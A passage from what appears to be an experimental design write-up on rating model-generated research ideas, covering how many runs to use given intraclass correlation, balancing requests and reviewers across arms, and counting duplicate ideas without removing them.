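| 5 | 141 | about 320 | Impossible |
| 10 | 141 | about 190 | about 450 |
| 20 | 141 | about 160 | about 210 |

With five runs and a ρ of 0.05, even an unlimited number of ideas would give no more information than 100 independent ones. The arms that experts rate may therefore need ten or more runs, and a pilot should estimate ρ before the experimenter fixes the number. Three to five runs may be enough for the other settings, which mainly show the shape of the curve.

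Every arm should get the same requests, and each run should contribute one idea per request, so that differences between topics aren't mistaken for effects of a defense. Each reviewer should also rate ideas from several arms, so that a lenient reviewer doesn't raise only one arm's scores. The analysis can then estimate the effects of run, request and reviewer jointly, much as Si and colleagues did in an additional check.

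Removing duplicate ideas before experts rate them would make the sample look more independent, but it would also hide repetition, which is one of the losses the experiment is meant to measure. Experts can instead rate a repeated idea once, and the analysis can apply that rating to every copy. A model that proposes the same good idea fifty times would then keep its high average novelty rating, but its count of distinct methods would be low.
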